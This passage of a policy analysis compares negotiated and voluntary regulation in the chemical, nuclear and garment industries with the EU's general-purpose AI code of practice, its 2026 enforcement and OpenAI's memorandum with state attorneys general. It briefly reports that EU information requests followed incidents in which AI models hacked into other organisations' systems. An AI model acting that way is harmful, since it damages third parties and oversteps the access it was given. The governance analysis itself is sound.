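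The disagreement about time depends heavily on a few cases. Besides the pesticide rule, Coglianese's list includes a rule on leaking chemical equipment that took five years, partly because Congress changed the underlying law. Without these two, his average falls from 1,013 days to 781, about 30% below the figure for the EPA's other rules. But new legislation and stubborn opponents delay conventional rules too, so it would be unfair to remove the delayed cases from only one side of the comparison. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese rejected all of Harter's criticisms. Schuck and Kochevar suggest that agencies may have chosen unusually difficult rules for negotiation, but Coglianese had looked for signs of this and found none.

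A negotiated agreement may not prevent lawsuits, because a committee can settle matters only among its members, and even they may object to details that emerge later. In negotiations over the EPA's rule on cleaner petrol, car makers, oil companies, producers of renewable fuel and environmental groups reached what one trade publication called a nearly litigation-proof agreement. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the oil industry's trade association and Texaco had sued over a provision on confidential data. A group of tanker-truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, sued over their liability for the fuel they carried. Venezuela and Brazil, whose refiners also sold petrol in the United States, won a case at the World Trade Organization.

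#### The participants' view

For *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Kerwin and Langbein (1995) telephoned about a hundred people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations and asked whether the effort had been worthwhile. Participants gave it an average rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and two thirds believed they had had a moderate or major effect on the outcome. They had learned a great deal, and they credited one another for this nearly four times as often as they credited the EPA.

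The choice of cases probably made the process look better than it was. Seven of the eight negotiations ended in agreement, and only six interviewees came from the one that failed. The researchers also dropped the troubled pesticide negotiation because they struggled to find its participants.

In a second phase, Kerwin and Langbein interviewed people who had worked on conventional rules. Freeman and Langbein report that, compared with this group, the negotiators were more satisfied, had learned more and thought more highly of the resulting rules. The advantage was smaller on other measures. According to Coglianese, a draft of the results showed that 85% of negotiators and 76% of the others thought the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

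Poorer groups found negotiation harder. In the first phase, 42% of environmental groups said the decision to join was difficult, compared with 23% of businesses. No environmental representative reported having all the information they needed. Schuck and Kochevar cite a finding that negotiators spent nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as participants in conventional rulemaking. Freeman and Langbein saw no sign that this gave rich groups more influence than they already had. However, *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (Langbein, 2002) concluded that negotiated rules might have more unequal outcomes than conventional ones.

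None of these studies measured whether the air became cleaner or whether companies complied better with negotiated rules. They are useful evidence about how to write terms, especially about the value of having opponents educate each other, but they provide very little evidence about how to make a company keep them.

### Chemical companies and voluntary codes

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme provides better evidence on compliance. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. The industry's US trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required members to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and relations with local communities. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations impose such codes mainly in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

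The companies had a shared interest in better behaviour, but each could leave the effort to others. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes the problem as one of collective costs. The public blames the whole industry for a careless company's accident, and when a careful company spends money on prevention, its competitors share the improved reputation for free. A programme may also suffer from adverse selection, in which the worst polluters join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems as a weakness of Responsible Care.

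King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the programme's members with non-members, using the emissions that US plants must report to the government. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the study sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for plant size and product type. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can defeat even a powerful industry programme that has no explicit sanctions.

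Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure. The slower progress therefore does not prove that membership made companies worse, but it is strong evidence that the codes did not make them much better. A later comparison also found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of that analysis, members' plants did 7–9% worse than others on air pollution weighted by toxicity.

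The programme has since introduced outside checks. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party checks at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures cannot show whether the checks caused the fall.

The same difficulty affects agreements between governments and industries. The OECD reviewed many of them in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003). Companies had met most of their targets, but the OECD found only a few cases in which the environment had improved significantly more than it would have without the agreements. Suppose an industry's emissions are already falling by 5% a year as it replaces old equipment. If it promises to cut them by 15% over four years, it will meet that target without doing anything extra.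 The industry usually knows the trend better than the government does, so it can steer the talks towards such a target.

The OECD thought that many agreements would work better if governments credibly threatened to use other measures when companies missed suitably demanding targets. An AI developer could also agree to an undemanding target, such as running tests it already runs, so high compliance would be weak evidence that the agreement had changed anything.

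### Nuclear operators

US nuclear companies faced the same temptation to leave safety to others, but they were under much stronger outside pressure. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, spend days at each plant watching people work. INPO then rates the plant and discusses the results privately with the industry's chief executives.

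In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees explained why the companies accepted this. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The law also requires every reactor operator to contribute to the compensation after a very costly accident, which gave the companies a financial stake in each other's safety. Peer pressure worked partly because an executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues whose businesses depended on the safety of that executive's plant.

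However, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then harshly criticised the company's management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on a regulator with the power to close a plant. The industry's mutual insurer added pressure by requiring INPO membership and basing premiums partly on INPO's ratings.

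Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, and other measures of safety improved. But the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years, and nearly all US reactors belonged to INPO, so there was no group of non-members for comparison. INPO's reviews can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed. And because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, people who live near a reactor cannot use them to question its operator.

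### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had visited factories in the building for clothing brands, but their audits did not prevent the collapse. Within weeks, global and Bangladeshi unions signed a five-year agreement with brands, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories.

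The brands promised to have independent engineers inspect their suppliers, to publish the results and to help make repairs affordable. They also had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. The unions brought two such cases in 2016. Both ended in settlements, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

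The first round of inspections found more than 80,000 hazards, such as missing fire doors and overloaded columns. By 2018 about 85% of them had been fixed, although most factories had missed their deadlines. These are the Accord's own figures, but they came from engineers who returned to check the work and published a report for each factory.

It is harder to say how much of this progress came from the unions' right to enforce the agreement. A group of mostly North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It had no union signatories, but it reported that its factories had completed 93% of repairs by the end of 2018. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two programmes covered different factories and counted repairs separately. But both cut off factories that refused to cooperate. The threat of losing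 customers may have mattered most to factory owners, while arbitration mattered more for keeping the brands committed.

*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compared garment workers with workers in other industries and found that conditions in the garment industry improved after the collapse. This result reflects the combined effect of the Accord, the Alliance and the government's increase in the industry's minimum wage during the same period. The Accord also depended on the host country's tolerance. Under pressure from the government and factory owners, it handed over its work in Bangladesh in 2020 to a local body in which the owners have seats.

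### Conditions for success and frontier AI

INPO and the Accord had several features that Responsible Care lacked in its early years. Frontier AI has each of them only in part.

| Condition | Responsible Care at first | INPO | Bangladesh Accord | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sanction | None | Closure by the regulator; higher premiums | Lost orders for factories; arbitration against brands | Fines in some places, but few powers to stop a model |
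| Independent inspection | None | INPO staff and peers from other companies | Engineers who published their findings | Evaluators whom developers usually choose and pay |
| A party with standing to enforce | None outside the industry | The regulator | The unions | Some regulators and business customers |
| Losses from other members' accidents | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation and a legal duty to share costs | Some damage to reputation | Possible public backlash, but also a chance to win customers |

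There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributed. INPO and the Accord also followed disasters that had made executives unusually willing to cooperate, and a similar agreement might have achieved less without a recent disaster.

Regulators would find it harder to enforce a shutdown against AI developers than against nuclear operators. US regulators license each reactor and can close it, and its owner cannot move it abroad. Most governments have no comparable licence for AI models. A regulator could order a company to stop offering a model online, but it could not recall a model already released for public download. In one respect AI is easier to regulate, because customers who lose one model can often switch to a competitor's, whereas a region may struggle to replace a large power plant. A government might therefore find it easier to suspend one product than to halt the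 whole industry.

Inspection is harder for AI than in any of these industries. An engineer can calculate whether a column will hold and check later whether the owner has strengthened it. No agreed test can establish that a frontier model is safe, and the developer may change the model after the inspection. Harter would have called the issue immature. These difficulties favour agreements that begin with access to information and leave room to revise the technical standards.

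INPO's peer inspections would also be difficult to copy. In the 1980s most US electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one company could study another's plant without threatening its sales. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so they would probably accept inspectors from a neutral body more readily than staff from a competitor.

The Accord's unions had standing because they signed the contract, and they represented the people who would die if a building collapsed. A union at an AI company could bargain for a similar right to arbitration, but its members would not be the main victims if a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers. The people at risk are scattered across many countries and have no common representative. Others could settle the terms without them, as happened to the tanker-truck companies in the dispute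 over petrol. Large customers can enforce their own contracts, but those contracts usually protect the customer's interests first.

Shared losses are the condition AI developers are most likely to meet without outside help, since a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all. But Responsible Care's members also shared a reputation, and it didn't make them improve faster than their competitors. That reputation gave them a reason to start a programme, but each company still saved money by doing less than it had promised. AI developers are far fewer than chemical companies, which should make it easier for them to notice when one falls behind. But a developer may gain customers when a competitor has to withdraw a model. A legislature could strengthen the common interest by copying the nuclear rule and making every frontier developer contribute to compensation after a major accident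 at any one of them.

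## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed rules to come out of talks between AI developers and a regulator. The code is an example of co-regulation, so unlike the chemical industry's early codes, it has a law behind it. That law, the AI Act of 2024, applies to companies whether or not they sign the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that break the law.

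### The duties in the Act

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other businesses can build products on it. *Article 53* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, covers every company that offers such a model in the EU. The company must document how it trained and tested the model, and show regulators the documents on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A company that releases its model under an open licence does not have to provide the technical documents or the guidance for other businesses, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

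Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as a biological attack or a loss of human control over AI. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattacks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously.

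The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, reported that the code's drafters wanted the extra duties to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at a time, but that the threshold would already have covered about 33 models. One company can have several models, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The Commission can also change the threshold.

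Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks, but it does not specify how many tests they should run or how much risk is acceptable. European standards bodies normally fill such gaps, but writing standards can take years. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice to guide companies in the meantime. It required the first one to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force.

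The idea of a code came out of bargaining. In a November 2023 paper, the governments of Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" for the models and called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had proposed codes of practice in its draft. The codes appeared during the final closed talks between the EU institutions, apparently as a result of the three governments' paper.

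### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited people to take part on 30 July 2024. It also opened a consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary at the end of September.

Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. The AI Office chose them but did not pay them. Most were computer scientists or specialists in AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and universities in Canada. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each one. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

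Even so, the process took less than a year, far less than the average for the US Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules. The Europeans had an easier task because the Act had already set companies' obligations and the chairs did not have to find a consensus. The chairs could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. But they could not force anyone to sign, so they had to give more weight to the large developers' objections than to anyone else's.

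The developers also had better access. The AI Office held dedicated workshops where model providers could talk to the chairs. Other participants met the chairs mainly at four plenary sessions, where few could speak. They could also send written comments, and the chairs were free to meet anyone who asked.

The legal reason for treating providers differently is that Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite them "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas campaign groups, academics and other businesses may "support the process". The practical reasons were that only providers could sign the code or would have to comply with it, and that they knew most about how their models worked. These are good reasons for consulting developers closely, but weaker ones for giving everyone else so little time with the chairs, since a campaign group may notice a risk that a developer would prefer to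 overlook.

National governments also had little influence, because the AI Board, on which they sit, set up its steering group for these models only after drafting had begun. The European Parliament had no formal role, but the drafters consulted its members in every round.

The AI Office wrote the template for the public summary of training content itself, largely outside the talks, after presenting its ideas to the participants once and inviting written comments. Every provider must use the template, because it is not part of the voluntary code. The Office could have written more of the rules this way if the Act had given it the power, but it would have had to rely more on its own knowledge of how companies build models.

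### What the code requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to set up a copyright policy. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is the most important for frontier developers.

Suppose a developer is training a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Under the safety chapter, the developer first writes a framework that sets limits on the risk the developer will accept. It tests the model at set points during development and compares the results with those limits. It then decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. It must also protect the unreleased model against theft, put named people in charge of risk, give its safety teams adequate resources and report serious incidents.

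The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model at release or shortly afterwards. The code therefore doesn't let the Office approve a model in advance, and officials may first read about a weakness when the public is already using the model. To stop a release, the Commission has to use its powers under the Act.

Soder and Prović observed that much of the chapter resembles safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already written, although it is more specific about what to test and when. The overlap made the chapter easier to sign, but high compliance would be little evidence that it had changed what companies do, as with many of the environmental targets in the OECD's review.

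The drafters weakened the requirement for external evaluation. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), by the legal scholar Martin Ebers in Verfassungsblog, reports that the third draft required developers to obtain an external assessment of systemic risks before putting a model on the market. The final version, as Soder and Prović describe it, requires external evaluation only in specific circumstances. A developer can therefore sometimes rely on its own staff to judge whether its model is safe. A year later, the Commission asked leading developers about external evaluation and sent them guidelines on how to carry it out.

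### Why companies signed

A company that refuses to sign must still meet every obligation in the Act and prove by other means that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about its methods. If a company has signed, the Commission mainly checks whether it is following the code, and can treat its commitments as a reason to reduce a fine.

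Suppose a developer that didn't sign the code would have to spend €30 million a year on its own way of complying with the Act and another €10 million on answering extra questions. It would gain by signing as long as the code cost less than €40 million a year, so it might accept a code somewhat more demanding than its own programme. Refusing to sign would save it much less than if there were no law.

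Signing the code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to obey the law, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that the EU adopted in July 2026, confirms that codes of practice carry no such presumption (Council of the EU, 2026).

The industry as a whole also had a reason to cooperate. If the drafters had not finished, or the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules, a form of penalty default. It could also have given a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which arguably would have made the code the only acceptable way to comply. The Digital Omnibus removed this second power but kept the first. A single company that refuses to sign now risks less, because the Commission can no longer extend an adequate code to it.

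Twenty-six companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including these five. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other well-known Chinese developer.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code's "over-reach" would hold back frontier AI in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). xAI must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

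Article 56 lets providers of less advanced models leave out the safety chapter, but it does not specify whether a company may sign only that chapter, as xAI did. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, and developers are unlikely to sue over a rule that gives them more freedom. The Commission thereby obtained safety commitments from a company that might otherwise have refused the whole code. But it also gave up some bargaining power, because it can no longer make a company accept the copyright rules in order to get the benefits of the safety chapter.

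In January 2026 the signatories formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that companies apply the code consistently. At its fourth meeting, in July, the Office discussed how information about a model's use after release could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Regular meetings help a regulator learn what companies can realistically do, but they also bring the risk of regulatory capture, which tripartism is meant to reduce.

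### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies had to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The AI Office promised that, during the first months, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027.

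The Commission can now take several steps, from informal talks to a fine. It does not have to take them in order.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Position of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Discuss problems informally, or hold a structured dialogue before a formal request | It can correct mistakes early |
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It must reply, and risks a fine if the answer is false or incomplete |
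| Model evaluation | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | It must provide the necessary access |
| Corrective measures | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It can offer commitments of its own |
| Fine | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | It has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires any request for information to warn the company about possible fines, so it can be fined even at this early stage.

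The rules on evaluation are unusually strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to demand any access the developer's own employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Officials can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch how they test its model. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the past 12 months. This reduces the problem of evaluators depending on developers for work.

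The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. This comes close to the power that Rosenbacke and colleagues look for in an outside supervisor, but the developer could go on selling the model outside the EU.

Negotiation can continue even at this stage. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, a developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can end the matter by making the offer legally binding, which a voluntary commitment is not. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which companies offer to change their behaviour to settle a case. If the developer breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. However, the talks would be between the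 developer and the Commission, and the people at risk would have no guaranteed part in them.

#### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August 2026 it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests followed a series of incidents in which AI models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

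Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and that about twenty others had to answer questions about copyright and their training data. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 covered the interview in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

The safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. The briefing puts this group alone at more than 30 companies, but Virkkunen's figures suggest that this was the total for both groups.

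Many summaries were missing at the time. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, counted 39 summaries in early August and estimated that another 20 models should have had one.

The choice of recipients fits the enforcement pyramid, since the AI Office began with persuasion and made a legally binding demand when companies did not respond. Companies seem to have avoided the copyright request by taking part in the dialogue, even if their summaries were late. This rewards cooperation, as Scholz's theory recommends, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company in the dialogue is making progress or stalling.

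The AI Office's staff will have a lot to check. Forty of the Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, and that the Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself. Until these facilities are ready, the Commission will have to rely more on what the companies tell it.

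Other people can give the Office information too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a model and believe its provider has broken the Act. If a business's complaint leads to proceedings, the business can comment before the Commission closes them. Members of the public can complain about finished AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot, but have no equivalent channel for the underlying models.

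### Objections to the code

Chatham House reports that campaigners accused the AI Office and the drafters of giving American technology companies privileged influence, and that some critics thought the drafts weakened the protection of users' fundamental rights. The changes between drafts give this complaint some support. Earlier versions contained protections for whistleblowers, but the final code only refers to an existing EU directive, which Soder and Prović think probably does not protect employees in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based. The new reporting channel may help employees keep their identity secret, but an American engineer whose employer identifies them could still lose their job.

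It is harder to show that lobbying caused the changes. The weaker rule on external evaluation could be a concession to developers, but it also addressed the legal objection that Article 55 does not explicitly require an outside assessment. The chairs must keep the drafting details confidential until July 2030 unless the AI Office releases them from this duty, so researchers cannot yet settle the question by asking them who demanded what.

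A week before the code's publication, more than 45 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act by two years and complained that the code went beyond the law. The Commission refused (The Decoder, *No grace period, no pause*, 2025), and Mistral signed the code anyway. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. After the code appeared, leading members of the European Parliament praised it as a compromise that kept the core protections despite intense lobbying. These members were not neutral, since they had supported the Act and taken part in the consultations.

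Ebers made the opposite complaint, that the drafters were asking for too much. In April 2025 he argued that a code should explain the Act's duties without adding to them. Besides external assessments, he objected to a requirement in the third draft that developers try to reduce the risk of other companies' products repeatedly infringing copyright. He thought such rules might be reasonable but wanted elected lawmakers to make them. He also criticised the Commission for letting academics with little legal experience draft the text without clear procedural rules.

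Part of Ebers's argument depended on the Commission formally approving the code and giving signatories a presumption that they were obeying the law. The Commission did neither; the AI Office and the AI Board only assessed the code as adequate, and companies remained free to comply in another way. Ebers also wrote that the European Parliament had no input, although the drafters had consulted its members.

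The code still affects companies that reject it. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code, so officials are likely to judge every company against it. A company that thinks a measure goes beyond the Act can refuse to adopt it and defend that choice, but it would face more questions and eventually need a court to decide who was right. Meta refused to sign and can still offer its models in Europe. The US administration therefore exaggerated when, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

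One of the co-chairs, a law professor who helped write the copyright chapter, concluded that nobody answers for the code as a whole. The chairs wrote it, the companies decided whether to sign, and the Commission and the AI Board endorsed it. There was no formal vote, and nobody controlled all three steps. When the final version appeared, it already reflected the limits each side had set, so the companies and the Commission could accept it within three weeks.

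He wrote with inside knowledge, but he was assessing a process he had taken part in, and he is bound by the same confidentiality rules as the other chairs. He also thought the arrangement benefited the code, because support from independent experts, companies and member states gave it a fairly broad basis. He considered the endorsement by the Commission and the Board the code's strongest claim to legitimacy.

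In Bovens's terms, the code can make developers accountable to the Commission even if nobody is accountable for its wording. A developer that fails to report an incident can be held to account regardless of who drafted the rule. The lack of accountability for the wording matters to people who think a rule is too weak. For example, an employee who wants to know why the whistleblower protections disappeared could ask the chairs, who may not discuss it, or the Commission, which can reply that independent experts wrote the text.

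The Digital Omnibus makes responsibility for future versions of the code somewhat clearer, because the Commission must now assess a code's adequacy itself, taking close account of the Board's opinion, and publish the result. Chatham House has also called for a public report on how the drafters handled lobbying and which meetings should have been open.

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. Signatories will then have to decide whether to sign any new version. If the Office tries to restore the stricter rule on external evaluation, developers can threaten not to sign and to use their own methods instead. The threat will be weaker if the Commission has shown by then that it examines non-signatories closely and can tell when their methods are inadequate.

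## Agreements between United States authorities and individual developers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so American officials have mostly negotiated with developers one at a time, using powers created for other purposes. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used charity law to obtain safety promises from OpenAI. In 2026, the federal government made voluntary arrangements to test new models before release and used export law against two models already on sale.

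### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. It ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. This structure made it difficult to raise capital and to pay employees in shares, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI therefore wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control.

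A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, but the people it exists to help can rarely check whether it does. In the United States, state attorneys general check on their behalf. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is mainly responsible for protecting the assets of charities that operate in the state. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

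Either attorney general could have asked a court to block the restructuring. Even an unsuccessful case might have delayed the money OpenAI hoped to raise, much as the environmentalists in Harter's example could delay a uranium mine. After pressure from both, OpenAI dropped its first plan in 2025 and kept the nonprofit in control. Jennings also hired a financial adviser to help judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion.

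Bonta described "extensive negotiations" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He and OpenAI reached a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a "statement of no objection" the next day on largely the same conditions. Bonta and Jennings promised not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI accepting these conditions. Bonta's promise depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information. It covered only this transaction, so California could still sue OpenAI over anything else.

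### The terms of the California memorandum

The memorandum (California Department of Justice, 2025) has 28 numbered terms, the most important of which concern decisions about safety. Term 8 requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters.

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost the company $300 million in lost sales. The directors are not allowed to weigh that money against the risk to the public, but they could still argue that a quick release serves the mission, for instance because hospitals need the model to find flaws in their own software. An outsider would struggle to prove that money was the real motive.

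Term 9 keeps OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit. It requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, and the attorney general must receive a copy. Under term 11, the committee can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors regularly receive. Term 14 gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one more director sits only on the nonprofit's board.

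Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop a system. The memorandum makes this clear for releases, but it is less clear for training and testing. Term 9 covers "model development", but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety matter, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee would have to approve a risky experiment on an unreleased model.

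Other terms keep the attorney general informed. Under term 18, members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available to meet it every quarter. Term 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Under term 19, the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice period gives the state time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give it an explicit veto.

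Under term 24, the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes about the memorandum. Under term 27, the parties can terminate it only if both consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, unlike a signatory of the EU's code. But a future attorney general friendlier to the company could agree to end the memorandum, which does not require a public hearing or a judge's approval first.

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. The attorney general would have to persuade the court to order OpenAI to comply or to grant some other remedy. A fixed fine would have been awkward because the charity signed the memorandum and would have to pay from assets that the attorney general has a duty to protect. Another weakness is that the charity controls the company's board only while it holds a special class of shares, which the charity's own board may decide to give up.

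The timing also favoured OpenAI. Before the restructuring was complete, the attorneys general could threaten to hold it up, but afterwards they had much less to withhold. Small steps, like those in Schelling's Red Cross example, might have helped. For instance, the states could have insisted that OpenAI appoint the extra nonprofit director before the restructuring took effect.

Critics objected most to the overlap between the two boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that the deal contained "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Bell's foundation belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. The precedent for such a transfer was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that started as a nonprofit, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave two foundations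 more than $3 billion in stock.

That remedy would have removed the conflict of interest, but a foundation that received only money or ordinary shares could not have halted the release of a model. The attorneys general gave up the nonprofit's independence to preserve its power over safety.

### The first year under the memorandum

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of OpenAI's promises. It is a project of two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. It found that OpenAI had kept five promises, and presumed that it had kept another eight because nothing public suggested otherwise. It suspected that OpenAI had broken three, judged one partly kept and another uncertain, and considered two not yet due.

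The reviewers' views may have made them quicker to suspect a breach. But their eight presumptions are more revealing than their suspicions, because they show that outsiders had little or no evidence about two fifths of the promises. The table shows the status of the main promises and includes one later appointment, which *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical website, describes as the minimum the memorandum required.

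| Term | OpenAI's promise | What was public by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety matters | The rule is in the company's charter, but little is known about how directors apply it |
| 9 | The safety committee has a contractual right of approval | The committee still belongs to the nonprofit, but OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
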